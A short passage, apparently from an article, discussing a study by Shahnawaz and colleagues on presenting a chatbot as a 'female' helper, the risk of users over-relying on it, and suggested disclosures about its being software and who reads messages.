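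Shahnawaz and colleagues nevertheless recommend presenting such a system as a "female" helper. They acknowledge that this could encourage people to rely on the system too much, or hide that it is a fallible machine. For example, the woman who felt more at ease checked one of the chatbot's answers on Google, found that it matched, and concluded that the rest would also be correct.

Her confidence may have been justified, because experts had selected the material and the researchers were reviewing the conversations. With a less reliable chatbot, the same comfort could have led her to believe a harmful answer. A designer could keep the feminine verb forms and tell users that the chatbot is software, what it cannot answer and who can read their messages. Another participant said she would change what she asked depending on the gender of the person reading her questions.
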